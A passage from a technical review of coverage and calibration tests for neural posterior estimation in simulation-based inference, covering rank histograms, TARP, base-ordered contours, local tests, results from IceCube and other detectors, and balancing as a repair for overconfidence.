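| ∪, with too many ranks at both ends | too narrow |
| ∩, with too many ranks in the middle | too wide |
| Too many high ranks | values too low |
| Too many low ranks | values too high |

The histogram can distinguish the two causes of low coverage that look the same on the highest-density curve. Talts and colleagues got a ∪-shaped histogram from a regression even though its computation was exact, because they drew the true slopes from a prior ten times as wide as the fitted model's.

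Talts and colleagues draw a band on the histogram that should contain 99% of the bar heights if only chance is at work. They recommend about 20 test cases per bar. With 1,000 cases and 50 bars, the band runs from roughly 10 to 32, so a bar can be half its expected height and still fall inside it. A cumulative plot of the ranks is better at showing small, consistent deviations. Talts and colleagues used 1,000 simulated surveys to check a fast approximation method on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Every bar of the histogram was inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks.

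With conventional algorithms the test takes a lot of computation, because each simulated dataset needs its own fit. Talts and colleagues used up to 10,000 datasets per experiment and ran them on computing clusters for up to a few hours. An amortized network only has to make one pass per test input and draw the samples. Neighbouring samples in an MCMC chain resemble each other, which produces false spikes at the ends of the histogram, so Talts and colleagues keep only widely spaced samples.

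Separate histograms for each label can't check how the labels vary together. Suppose that in the true posterior, two labels each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A network that gets both widths right but treats the labels as independent produces two flat histograms. Ranking the difference between the labels would reveal the mistake, because the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the true posterior and 1.41 in the network's. Researchers can rank any such combination, but they have to identify it themselves. For the falling feather, Delaunoy ranked the product of the strength of gravity and the drag coefficient.

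#### Random points

Lemos and colleagues developed "Tests of Accuracy with Random Points", or TARP, for problems with many labels and no computable density. Their regions are balls around a reference point:

1. For each test pair, choose a reference point z_r at random. The choice may depend on the input.
2. Draw n samples from the network's output.
3. Set u to the share of samples that are closer to the reference point than the true label is.

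A trial of the test used a simplified astronomy problem, reconstructing a galaxy's image after another galaxy's gravity has distorted it. Each image had 256 pixels, and every pixel was a label. With 500 simulations and 1,000 samples for each, the test passed an exact sampler and detected the bias in an approximate one.

TARP has a theorem that the other tests lack. A network's output is the exact posterior if its coverage equals c at every level c, for every possible rule that assigns a reference point to each input. This holds if the network's density and the true posterior density are both continuous and the network gives some probability to every label that can occur.

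To see why, take a ball around z_r(x) that holds a share c of the predicted probability. Write p̄ and q̄ for the average true and predicted densities inside it. The ball's volume is c/q̄, so it holds a true probability of c·p̄/q̄, and

coverage(c) = c · E_p(x) [ p̄ / q̄ ]

Correct coverage means that the ratio p̄/q̄ averages 1 over the inputs. This must hold even when the reference points move for some inputs but not others, so the ratio for any given input can't depend on where the ball is. As c approaches zero, the balls shrink to points, and the true density becomes a constant multiple of the predicted one. The constant is 1 because both densities integrate to 1.

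The theorem requires correct coverage under every rule for placing the reference points, including rules that depend on the input, while a real test uses one rule on a limited number of cases. Lemos and colleagues show that such a test can pass a network that only outputs the prior. They drew the true label from N(0, 1) and made 50 measurements of it with noise of width 0.1, so the exact posterior is much narrower than the prior. When they chose the reference points without looking at the measurements, the network passed, because the true labels and the network's samples were both draws from the prior and lay at the same typical distances from the points. When they placed each point near the first measurement, the network failed, because the true label was usually much closer to the point than the samples were.

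The curves are also read differently from highest-density curves. If the predicted distribution is too narrow, a ball that reaches the true label tends to contain nearly all of the samples or almost none, so u is too often close to 0 or 1. In the toy problem, if the predicted distribution is half as wide as it should be and the reference points are far off to one side, the 10% region contains the label 26% of the time and the 90% region contains it 74% of the time. The curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If the predicted distribution is too wide, the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it.

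The usual rule for reading a TARP plot is that a curve above the diagonal means the predicted uncertainties are too large and a curve below it means they are too small. With distant reference points, this is right only for levels above 50%. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) gives the usual rule, but its curve follows the diagonal closely, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the rule. The average distance from the diagonal also isn't comparable between tests. For the half-width output, it is 0.20 with highest-density regions and 0.10 with distant reference points.

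TARP also depends on how one measures distance. If one label is an energy that ranges up to a million and another is an angle in radians, the energy determines almost all of the distance and the test barely checks the angle. Lemos and colleagues rescale every label to lie between 0 and 1. With that scaling, changing the distance formula or the distribution of reference points made little difference to most of their results. TARP detected the cancelling errors that the highest-density test missed. A rank histogram of the label would have missed them too, because it would have been flat.

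#### Base-ordered contours

Glüsenkamp tests coverage with a normalizing flow's inverse map. If the flow's output is the exact posterior, the inverse map turns true labels into draws from the base distribution. With a standard Gaussian base in d dimensions, the squared length of such a draw follows a known distribution, χ² with d degrees of freedom. The test needs no samples from the network:

1. Map the true label z back to its base point s.
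2. Compute the squared length |s|² = s₁² + … + s_d².
3. Set u to the probability that a χ² variable with d degrees of freedom is smaller than |s|².

In two dimensions the last step has a simple formula:

u = 1 − exp(−|s|²/2)

Suppose the inverse map takes a label to the vector (1.2, 0.9). The vector's squared length is 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, so u is 1 − exp(−1.125) = 0.675 and the label lies on the 67.5% contour. A circle of radius 1 holds 39% of the probability, and the 68% circle has a radius of about 1.5.

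Each test case takes very little extra computation, because computing the log loss already involves finding the base point, the point in the flow's base space that corresponds to the true parameters. The base distribution is Gaussian by construction, so the calculation is exact for any posterior shape, even a ring or a crescent. Physicists have long used χ² values to get regions from conventional likelihood fits, but that method relies on having enough data to make the likelihood nearly Gaussian.

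The squared length of a base point doesn't depend on its direction, so if every base point had a positive first coordinate but the lengths had the right distribution, the network would be consistently wrong in one direction and still pass. Delaunoy describes a stricter test by Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, which checks that each base coordinate has the right distribution and that the coordinates are independent.

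### Directions on a sphere

Flows on a sphere often start from a uniform distribution, which has no centre from which to order the contours. Glüsenkamp's solution is to start from a Gaussian in the plane and add a fixed map that spreads it evenly over the sphere. The map keeps the compass angle of each base point and turns its distance r from the origin into an angle θ from the north pole:

cos θ = 1 − 2 exp(−r²/2)

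For a point at distance r from the centre of a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, exp(−r²/2) is uniform between 0 and 1. Setting cos θ = 1 − 2exp(−r²/2), where θ is the angle from the north pole, therefore makes cos θ uniform between −1 and 1. This spreads the points evenly over the sphere, because bands of equal height on a sphere have equal areas. The centre of the Gaussian maps to the south pole, and circles around it map to the edges of caps around that pole. The base point (1.2, 0.9) lands 69.5° from the north pole, on the edge of a cap that covers 67.5% of the sphere. A flexible flow then reshapes the even spread into the posterior, and the cap becomes a region of sky that holds 67.5% of the predicted probability.

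A similar formula works for angles on a circle. Above two dimensions there is no complete formula, so the software solves for the angle numerically. The method also handles combinations, such as a position in the plane and a direction on a circle. In that case the three base coordinates jointly follow a single Gaussian, so the test uses a χ² distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Conditional normalizing flows for IceCube event reconstruction* (2023) adopted the spherical calculation for neutrino directions.

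### When base order and density order disagree

Base-ordered contours are always in one piece because a smooth invertible map can't split a disc, while highest-density regions can be in several pieces. Both kinds have the right coverage for the exact posterior, but for an imperfect network, coverage tests using the two kinds can give opposite results.

The true posterior might again have two equal peaks of width 0.1 at −1 and +1, while the network outputs peaks in the right places but only half as wide. In one dimension, the base-ordered region at level c is the central interval that leaves equal probability on each side. At the 10% level, this interval covers the gap between the peaks and just reaches their inner edges.

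| Level | Coverage, highest-density regions | Coverage, base-ordered regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% | 74% |

The network is overconfident at every level under the highest-density test, but it appears conservative at 10% and perfectly calibrated at 50% under the base-ordered test.

Glüsenkamp illustrates the problem with a flow trained on a distribution shaped like the letter "M" on a sphere. The flow fitted the shape, but its 10% and 30% base-ordered contours enclosed low-density areas away from the letter's strokes. He warns that in the extreme case such contours can end up on the opposite side of the sphere. Many different maps produce nearly the same distribution, and the log loss doesn't favour those that send the centre of the base distribution to the centre of the posterior.

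His remedy is to add a term to the training loss:

R = −m · b + Var( m · eᵢ )

Here m is the mean direction of the predicted distribution, b is the direction the flow maps the centre of the base to, and the eᵢ are points on the 50% base-ordered contour. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the first part is lowest when b, the centre of the contours, coincides with m. The variance is lowest when every point on the 50% contour is equally far from m. For labels in ordinary space, distances replace the dot products.

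With this term, the contours for the letter "M" lined up much better. Ideally the term only selects among maps that fit equally well. But an elongated posterior can't have a circular 50% contour around its mean, so a heavy weight on the variance would probably distort the fit. Glüsenkamp also cautions that the term may not help when a posterior has narrow peaks far apart. In such cases, he recommends either computing the highest-density regions numerically or reporting the base-ordered regions. With the second option, users get the same regions that the researchers tested, but an astronomer would also have to search the empty sky between two peaks.

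### How many test cases?

Each test case is a hit or a miss, so the measured coverage at level c has a standard error of about

√( c(1 − c) / N )

At the 68% level, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.1 percentage points with 500 test cases and 0.5 with 10,000. If a network's 68% regions contain the truth 65% of the time, the shortfall is 1.4 standard errors with 500 cases, which could easily be chance, and more than six with 10,000.

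| Test cases | Standard error at 68% | At 90% | At 99% | Largest gap anywhere on the curve, exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |

The last column is wider because a curve can deviate from the diagonal at many points. Neighbouring points also share most of their test cases, so they tend to deviate in the same direction. A long stretch of curve slightly below the diagonal is therefore much weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of independent measurements. The standard error at the 99% level looks small, but with 500 cases it is based on about five expected misses.

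The formula assumes independent test cases. Thiele describes how cosmologists save computing time by placing many versions of the galaxies in one simulation of the underlying matter. This doesn't harm the average loss, but test cases that share a simulation are correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Thiele also recommends reserving some diagnostics for the final test, because researchers who tune a network until its coverage curve looks right can overfit to that curve.

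Checking coverage separately for different kinds of input takes many more cases. If 10,000 simulated neutrinos were spread evenly over 20 energy ranges, each range would have 500 events, and the standard error of its measured coverage at the 68% level would be back to 2.1 percentage points. High-energy events are rare in many simulations, so the ranges that matter most for alerts may have far fewer than 500.

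## What a passed coverage test does and does not show

A network that outputs the exact posterior passes every coverage test, apart from chance failures. A network can also pass without outputting the exact posterior, though researchers sometimes write as if it couldn't. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, concludes that its network "passes the TARP test and is thus well calibrated". That is fair if "well calibrated" means calibrated on average over the simulated test cases. Passing the test doesn't show that the network's credible regions are as small as the data allow, or that they have the right coverage for a particular input or a particular true label.

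### Passing without learning much

In the toy problem, suppose a network ignores the reading and always outputs the prior, N(0, 1). Its 68% region is always −1 to 1, and exactly 68% of labels lie in it. Coverage is also exact at every other level, so the network passes the highest-density test and has a flat rank histogram.

A network can also pass after learning only part of the information in the reading. Suppose it uses only the sign of x and outputs the correct distribution of z for that sign. Among cases with a positive reading, the labels follow that distribution, so coverage is again exact. Knowing the sign lowers the log loss by ln 2 − ½, or 0.19 nats.

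| What the network uses | Standard deviation of its output | Coverage | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | exact at every level | 1.42 |
| The sign of the reading | 0.83 | exact at every level | 1.23 |
| The whole reading | 0.71 | exact at every level | 1.07 |

In *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) prove that a network passes a coverage test whenever it outputs the true distribution of the label given some summary of the input, p(z|g(x)), however much g leaves out.

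Glüsenkamp saw what looks like the same progression while training a network to infer position and direction in his simulated detector. Coverage was already good by the end of the loss's rapid initial fall. The loss then kept falling slowly, and the regions shrank while coverage stayed good. Stopping training once the coverage curve looked right would therefore have given needlessly large regions. He reports the pattern as an empirical observation and leaves the explanation to later work. Coverage can also get worse later in training, as it did for Carrell and colleagues' image classifiers.

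The log loss can't replace the coverage test either. In the toy problem, a network with the right centre but regions 30% too narrow has a better log loss than the prior (1.24 against 1.42), yet the network's 68% regions contain the label only 52% of the time. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) makes the same point about simulation-based inference, citing the overconfident networks that Hermans and colleagues found.

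Researchers need to report both coverage and log loss. Coverage has a known target, but a network can reach it without using the input. Using the input improves the log loss, but the lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so the loss can only rank networks against each other. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on a Gaussian problem with eight labels. The networks' errors in highest-density coverage were indistinguishable, although their KL divergences from the true posterior were very different.

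*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup et al., 2026) recommends reporting a proper loss alongside coverage. In one of its experiments, the labels z are spread evenly between −5 and 5 and the inputs are x = z² + noise, so most posteriors have two equal peaks, one at a positive z and one at a negative z. The loss in the table is the continuous ranked probability score, a proper loss that researchers can estimate from samples.

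| Output distribution | Average distance of the coverage curve from the diagonal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian with a learned width | 0.006 | 1.51 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.011 | 1.29 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.012 | 1.29 |

The single Gaussian had the best coverage and clearly the worst loss. Its own 50% regions would lie in the gap between the peaks, where there are hardly any labels, so they can't explain its good coverage. The likely explanation is that Baattrup and colleagues used a conformal version of the test, which sets the size of the regions from held-out examples. Conformal methods guarantee average coverage even if the network's posterior is a poor approximation, but they don't guarantee coverage for each input (*CP4SBI*, 2025). Passing the test after this adjustment is therefore not evidence that the network fits well.

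### Errors that cancel between groups

In the earlier example, half of all events are clear, with a posterior width of 0.5, and half are faint, with a width of 2. If a network predicts the right centre for every event but can't distinguish the two kinds, its best possible output is an equal mixture of the two Gaussians each time.

| Level | Coverage for clear events | Coverage for faint events | Average |
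|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| 68% | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

A coverage curve can lie exactly on the diagonal even when no event has regions of the right size, because regions that are too large for some events offset regions that are too small for others. For this reason, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes calibration tests as necessary but not sufficient, even when there is only one label to infer.

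If the badly fitted group is small, a model can pass the test even when the errors don't cancel. Suppose the 68% regions are correct for 90% of events but contain the truth only 40% of the time for the other 10%. Overall coverage is then 65%, a shortfall that a test with 500 cases could easily miss.

Baattrup and colleagues advise checking coverage separately in bins, for example by signal strength. IceCube's team found its undersized shower regions by checking coverage in energy bins. Binning works if someone already suspects which property matters and each bin has enough cases.

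### Local coverage tests

Ideally, a test would measure coverage at every input. But the test set usually has only one label for each input, so there is nothing to average over. Zhao and colleagues get around this by treating local coverage as something to predict from the input. For a single numerical label, their test works as follows:

1. For each test pair, compute u, the share of the predicted probability that lies below the true label.
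2. For each level c, record a 1 if u is below c and a 0 otherwise.
3. Train a regression model to predict these ones and zeros from the input x. Its output, r_c(x), estimates how often u falls below c for inputs like x.
4. Average (r_c(x) − c)² over the levels. A large value suggests a bad fit at x.
5. Replace every u with a random number between 0 and 1, retrain the regression, and repeat many times to see how large this average gets by chance.

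The network's output at x is the exact posterior if and only if the true value of r_c(x) is c at every level c. The regression effectively pools the labels of similar inputs, on the assumption that coverage changes smoothly with x.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with correlation 0.8. The label is their sum plus noise of width 1. A model given only x₁ produced a flat rank histogram on 200 test points. A global version of the new test, which averages the local results, rejected that model (p = 0.004) but not a model given both inputs (p = 0.894).

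The local results also showed where the first model failed. It effectively substitutes 0.8x₁ for x₂. When x₂ does equal 0.8x₁, the 68% regions of a perfect version of the model contain the label 76% of the time. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the regions are centred too low by 1, and coverage is 55%.

In another experiment, they trained networks to infer the rotation angle of galaxies from synthetic images. Round galaxies made up 90% of the images and elongated ones 10%. The network with the lowest loss generally fitted the round galaxies well, but the local test revealed severe bias for the elongated ones.

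#### What limits local tests

The regression can find only errors it can predict from its input. If it were given only x₁, the model that was also given only x₁ would pass the test. Multicalibration depends on its auditors in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that the test's ability to detect errors depended on the regression's accuracy.

High-dimensional inputs make an accurate regression hard to train. Splitting each of 20 input features into high and low gives about a million combinations, so a test set of 10,000 would have no examples of most of them. A neural network can generalise between combinations, but for an input like IceCube's light patterns it would need to extract nearly as much information as the network under test, usually from much less data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says that ordinary coverage tests typically take 1,000 to 10,000 simulations.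 Thiele warns that local tests take more, and may be infeasible in realistic cases.

When a network predicts several labels at once, "the share of probability below the label" has no single meaning. Researchers can use highest-density regions instead, but then a network can have perfect coverage at every input and still output the wrong distribution. In the toy problem, if a network outputs N(x/2 + 0.71, v), too many labels could fall on one side of its centre, but with a suitable v, 68% of them could still fall inside its 68% region.

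*L-C2ST* (2023), by Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, replaces the coverage test with a classifier. The classifier takes an input and a set of labels, and is trained to distinguish true labels from labels sampled from the network. If it does no better than chance near the observed input, the network passes there. The test works with any number of labels, but a pass may only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect a difference.

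A newer test, *CoLT* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025), modifies the random-point test by training a second network to choose the reference point for each input. This network learns to pick the point where the predicted and true probabilities of a surrounding ball differ most. The test can also learn a measure of distance, which helps when posteriors lie on thin curved surfaces. A standard statistical test then checks the result on fresh cases.

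In one trial, the true labels lay on a thin, branching shape, and Chen and colleagues blurred the predicted samples slightly. With a blur of 0.015, CoLT detected the error in 88% of runs, while a classifier trained on all inputs at once never did. With a blur of 0.04, CoLT detected it in 100% of runs and the classifier in 6.5%. Tests using random reference points or rank histograms did a little better than the classifier but much worse than CoLT. These were artificial errors in problems with known posteriors, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly trained search can miss real discrepancies.

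For researchers who care about one dataset, *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rank histogram to check the inference conditional on the data already observed, instead of over everything the prior allows.

### Coverage for a fixed true label

The exact posterior has the right coverage for every input, but not for every true label. In the toy problem, its 68% region is x/2 ± 0.71. Writing x as z + ε, where ε is the noise, the region contains the label when

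|z − ε| ≤ 1.41

If the label z is 0, the region contains it 84% of the time. If z = 2, the region contains it only when the noise is at least 0.59, which happens about 28% of the time. The region is pulled towards zero, where most labels are, so it contains typical labels more often than unusual ones. Averaged over all labels, coverage is still 68%.

A frequentist confidence region has to contain the truth at the stated rate for every fixed true value. In this problem x ± 1 does so, because the noise is between −1 and 1 in 68% of cases. It has the opposite weakness:

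| Cases considered | Exact posterior region, x/2 ± 0.71 | Frequentist region, x ± 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 68% | 68% |
| True label is 0 | 84% | 68% |
| True label is 2 | 28% | 68% |
| Reading is 0 | 68% | 84% |
| Reading is 2 | 68% | 50% |

Both kinds of region have the right average coverage, so an expected-coverage test can't show which guarantee a user has. A regression trained on z instead of x would estimate the coverage for each true label.

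The choice matters less as the data get better. If the noise in the toy problem had a width of 0.1 instead of 1, the posterior's 68% region would contain a true label of 2 about 68% of the time. The choice matters most for weak signals and for labels that are rare in the training data.

### One alert or many events

An astronomer who receives a neutrino alert knows the pattern of light but not the true direction of the source. The astronomer needs the probability that the source lies in a particular region given that pattern, which the posterior provides. In the toy problem, the interval x ± 1 contains the true value 68% of the time over repeated experiments, but that figure is of little use after a reading of 2, because the interval contains the true value only half the time after such readings.

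The argument against the Bayesian guarantee is that unusual sources are often the interesting ones. The posterior assumes that unusual labels are as rare as they were in training, so its regions miss them more often than stated. The Bayesian guarantee still seems better for following up a single alert, provided that the prior reasonably describes the sources that exist.

The case for the frequentist guarantee is stronger when the question is about one fixed value. Suppose an analyst rejects a hypothesis whenever its value lies outside the 68% region. If the true value is 2, an analyst using the exact posterior will falsely reject it 72% of the time, not 32%. Delaunoy points out that for a constant such as the strength of gravity, no experiment could yield several values to average over. An analyst who counts how many alerts' regions contain a particular galaxy has a similar problem, because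 the relevant coverage is the coverage at that galaxy's position.

Multiplying the posteriors from separate measurements can give a badly wrong result even if every posterior is exact. Suppose 100 independent readings of the same label, z = 2, have an average of 2. Each posterior is N(xᵢ/2, 1/2), and their product is a Gaussian centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the true value is 14 standard deviations from the centre. The error arises because the product includes the prior 100 times. Including it once gives a centre of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

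For this reason Thiele advises against neural posterior estimation when several independent measurements share the same parameters, and recommends learning the likelihood instead. Even a flat prior leads to errors. Counting a constant 100 times changes nothing, but a network rounds off the prior's sharp edges, and multiplication magnifies the error.

Other analysts want the distribution of labels across a whole catalogue. Baattrup and colleagues show that single best answers make this distribution too narrow unless the posteriors have no width. In the toy problem, the centres x/2 have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for the labels. Drawing one random value from each event's posterior restores the correct spread, but only if the catalogue matches the training prior. If the real labels had a standard deviation of 2, that of the draws would be 1.32. Draws from a network that always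 outputs the prior would reproduce the training distribution whatever the catalogue contained.

### What a pass and a failure are evidence for

A pass rules out some common faults. If a network's 68% regions contain the true value in 68% of 10,000 independent cases, their average coverage is very unlikely to be off by more than about a percentage point. The network isn't overconfident on average, and a single adjustment to the size of all its regions would gain little. Thiele notes that these tests isolate poor training from errors in the simulator, because the test cases come from the same simulator as the training cases. A pass therefore doesn't show that the simulator is accurate.

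*Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) is mostly careful about what its calibration tests show. It used 4,999 simulations to test a network that infers the parameters of pairs of stars, and it limits its conclusion to "the assumed generative model". It also claims good calibration "across the full 16-dimensional parameter space", which seems too strong because its rank histograms check one parameter at a time. It adds that problems with real stars would more likely come from the generative model or the data than from the network. That is reasonable for typical systems, but the network could be miscalibrated for a small group of unusual ones.

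A clear failure is more conclusive than a pass. The exact posterior passes whichever regions the researcher chooses, so a failure beyond chance means that the network's output is not the posterior for those test cases. The network may be poorly trained, the test cases may come from a different distribution, or the test may have a bug. An average coverage curve doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

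A failed coverage test also does not show that the error is large enough to matter. With a million test cases, the standard error at the 68% level is 0.05 percentage points, so a network with 67.8% coverage would fail by four standard errors, even though hardly any astronomer would change an observation because of an error that small.

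## What coverage tests have found in trained networks, and the repairs

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues used months of computing time to test the coverage of simulation-based inference, and published the results in 2022. Delaunoy's thesis describes the study and the repairs that he and others have tried since. Later tests on neutrino detectors and binary stars found the same kinds of fault, though one network came close to passing.

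### The 2022 study

The study compared seven methods. Two were amortized: neural posterior estimation, which trains a normalizing flow on log loss, and neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier. The other five fit one posterior at a time. Some use approximate Bayesian computation, which draws labels from the prior, runs the simulator and keeps the labels whose simulated data resemble the real data. Others train a network in rounds, drawing most of each round's simulations from labels that looked plausible in the previous round.

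The seven test problems included an epidemic spreading over a grid, a queue of customers, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and colliding black holes. Each method had between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Hermans and colleagues trained five amortized networks at each training-set size and tested them on at least 5,000 new pairs. They tested the non-amortized methods on only 300 cases, because those methods need a new fit for each case. Testing a typical non-amortized method still took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

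Hermans and colleagues found that every method they tested produced overconfident regions on at least one problem. They show the results as coverage curves and don't count the failures. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and with the methods that fit one posterior at a time. More simulations usually helped but didn't guarantee good coverage.

The toy problem shows why a shortage of data leads to overconfidence. Suppose a network can output only N(ax, s²) and fits a and s² to ten training pairs. The fitted s² is too small on average because a was fitted to the same ten labels, and the output doesn't account for the error in a. The network's 68% regions contain about 61% of new labels, and its 95% regions about 89%. A network with millions of parameters instead of two can be much more overconfident.

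Another risk of training in rounds is that if one round wrongly rules out some labels, the next rarely simulates them, so the network gets little evidence to correct the mistake. Hermans and colleagues suggest this may be one reason sequential methods performed poorly.

Averaging the outputs of five networks trained on the same simulations gave consistently higher coverage than a typical single network, and larger ensembles raised it further. But some ensembles remained overconfident. Training each member on a random resample of the simulations, a method called bagging, didn't always help. Hermans and colleagues suspect this is because a resample contains fewer distinct examples.

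### Posteriors from a classifier

Neural ratio estimation doesn't train on the log loss of the label z, so the argument that training fits a posterior needs an extra step. The method works as follows:

1. Take simulated pairs (x, z) and call them matched.
2. Make an equal number of shuffled pairs by combining each input with a label from a different simulation.
3. Train a classifier on cross-entropy to give the probability d(x, z) that a pair is matched.

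The best possible output is

d(x, z) = p(x, z) / ( p(x, z) + p(x) p(z) )

and its odds give the posterior:

d / (1 − d) = p(z|x) / p(z)

Multiplying the odds by the prior therefore gives p(z|x). In the toy problem, a label of 1 has a prior density of 0.242 and, given a reading of 2, a posterior density of 0.564. The ratio is 2.33, so a perfect classifier gives the pair a 70% chance of being matched.

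The earlier proof applies to this classifier, but the label is now "matched" or "shuffled", and the input is the whole pair. Training minimises the KL divergence for that two-way label. The posterior for z is then calculated from the classifier's output, and this calculation can magnify errors. If the correct output for a pair is 99% and the classifier gives 99.9%, the expected loss rises by only 0.014 nats, but the estimated posterior density at that pair's z is about ten times the correct value. The estimated densities also needn't integrate to one, so Hermans and colleagues normalised them on a grid.

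### The case for regions that are too large

Hermans and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an approximate posterior by the direction of its errors as well as their size. In their example, one approximation is too narrow and another is too wide. A classifier distinguishes each from the true posterior equally well, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only the narrow one would lead a scientist to exclude values that are still plausible.

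Delaunoy applies this to dark matter. Astronomers try to infer the mass of the dark-matter particle, and low masses correspond to "warm" dark matter, for which the sterile neutrino is a candidate. An overconfident posterior that favours high masses could lead them to rule out the sterile neutrino by mistake, whereas credible regions that are too wide would leave the question open.

The argument is convincing for a study that aims to exclude hypotheses, but it needs a limit, because the prior never excludes too much either. The falling-feather example in Delaunoy's thesis shows that a researcher who looks only at calibration tests can discard the better approximation. The tests rejected the output of neural posterior estimation but not that of ratio estimation. Yet the average log-probability of the true values was 1.55 for the rejected output and 0.90 for the other, so the rejected output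 was closer to the true posterior by 0.65 nats.

### Results from working systems

#### Neutrinos in IceCube

Abbasi and colleagues tested their direction network on about 10,000 simulated showers and two sets of about 20,000 tracks. Coverage for showers looked good when all energies were combined, but this hid regions that were too small at high energies.

The training set had millions of showers near 1 TeV but only a few hundred thousand above 1,000 TeV. The team sampled them so that all energies would count about equally, which meant the network saw each high-energy shower more often and overfitted those first. Longer training would have improved its predictions for low-energy showers, so any single stopping point was a compromise.

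There were more high-energy tracks, and the network hardly overfitted them. The oversized regions for these tracks probably come from the high final learning rate instead. The conventional method for tracks has worse problems. Even after a correction that widens its regions according to energy, the outer ones fail to contain the true direction too often, especially for tracks that start inside the detector.

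#### Radio signals in ice

Heyer and colleagues trained on 1.8 million simulated events for each of two detector parts, one with antennas near the surface and one with antennas down to 150 metres. They kept 100,000 events per part for the final results. All the regions were too small, and the shortfall depended on the type of event. Most neutrino interactions make a single shower of particles that develops regularly. When an electron neutrino turns into an electron, the showers develop much more irregularly.

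| Detector part and predicted quantity | Largest shortfall, regular showers | Largest shortfall, electron showers |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, energy | 4 points | 9 points |
| Deep, energy | 5 points | 13 points |
| Shallow, direction | 10 points | 17 points |
| Deep, direction | 9 points | 14 points |

With about 50,000 test events of each type, chance accounts for only a few tenths of a point. If the regions on the sky were circular Gaussians with the right centres, they would need about 1.3 times the area to make up a shortfall of 10 points and about 1.6 times to make up 17 points, a difference large enough for an astronomer to notice.

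#### Eclipsing binary stars

*Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* reports much better coverage. Its network infers 16 properties of a pair of stars, such as their masses, temperatures and distance, from brightness measurements. On 4,999 held-out simulations, coverage of the 50%, 68%, 90% and 95% intervals was typically within one or two percentage points of the stated level. The exception was the orbit's orientation angle, for which coverage was one to three points too low at all four levels.

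The paper says the small deviations are consistent with chance for about 1,000 trials. But with 4,999 trials, the standard error at the 68% level is 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point deviation is about three standard errors. Some of the deviations are probably not due to chance, though they are too small to matter for most purposes. The paper plausibly attributes the larger shortfall for the orbital angle to nearly circular orbits, which have almost no orientation to infer. Another possible cause is that the network's scale puts 0° and 360° at opposite ends, although they are the same direction.

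The choice of network is more questionable. The paper chose a larger network because it was well calibrated and had the narrowest intervals, but some smaller networks had a slightly lower validation loss. If the differences in validation loss were real, the chosen network was further from the posterior, on average, than those smaller networks.

### Balancing

One repair for overconfidence adds a penalty to the training loss. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues introduced it for ratio estimation. They call a classifier balanced if its average output on matched pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to 1. Since half the pairs are matched, this is the same as saying that the average output over all pairs is one half, which is the true share of matched pairs. Richard and Lippmann recommended this check for classifiers in 1991. Balancing turns the check into a penalty:

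λ ( E_matched[d] + E_shuffled[d] − 1 )²

The exact classifier is balanced, so with unlimited data the penalty doesn't change which classifier is best. A classifier that always outputs 50% is also balanced, and it makes the posterior equal to the prior.

A small example shows how the penalty discourages overconfidence. The label is a fair coin toss, and the reading agrees with it 80% of the time, so the exact posterior assigns 80% probability to the label that the reading indicates. The table, computed with λ = 100, shows what happens if a network outputs some other probability q, which converts to a classifier output of q/(q + ½).

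| Probability given to the reading's answer | Excess log loss (nats) | Balancing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the prior | 0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 80%, the exact posterior | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The log loss is similar for the mistaken values 70% and 90%, but the penalty is five times as large for 90%. Extra confidence raises the classifier's output only slightly when the reading is right but lowers it a lot when the reading is wrong, so the average output falls below one half.

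A balanced classifier can still be overconfident, because its outputs for agreeing and disagreeing pairs can vary separately. In the coin example, outputs of 70% for agreeing pairs and 13% for disagreeing pairs are balanced but imply a posterior of 94%. Delaunoy proves that for any balanced classifier, the ratio of the exact output to the estimated one averages at least 1 over matched pairs. The overconfident classifier in the coin example also satisfies this condition, although he takes it as a sign of caution. He acknowledges that such results provide intuition but no guarantee.

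On six benchmark problems with 10,000 test pairs each, ordinary ratio estimation was often overconfident, especially with few simulations. Averaged over five runs, the balanced version was conservative on all six problems for every number of simulations tested. It gave the true values a lower log-probability than the ordinary version, but the gap closed as the number of simulations grew.

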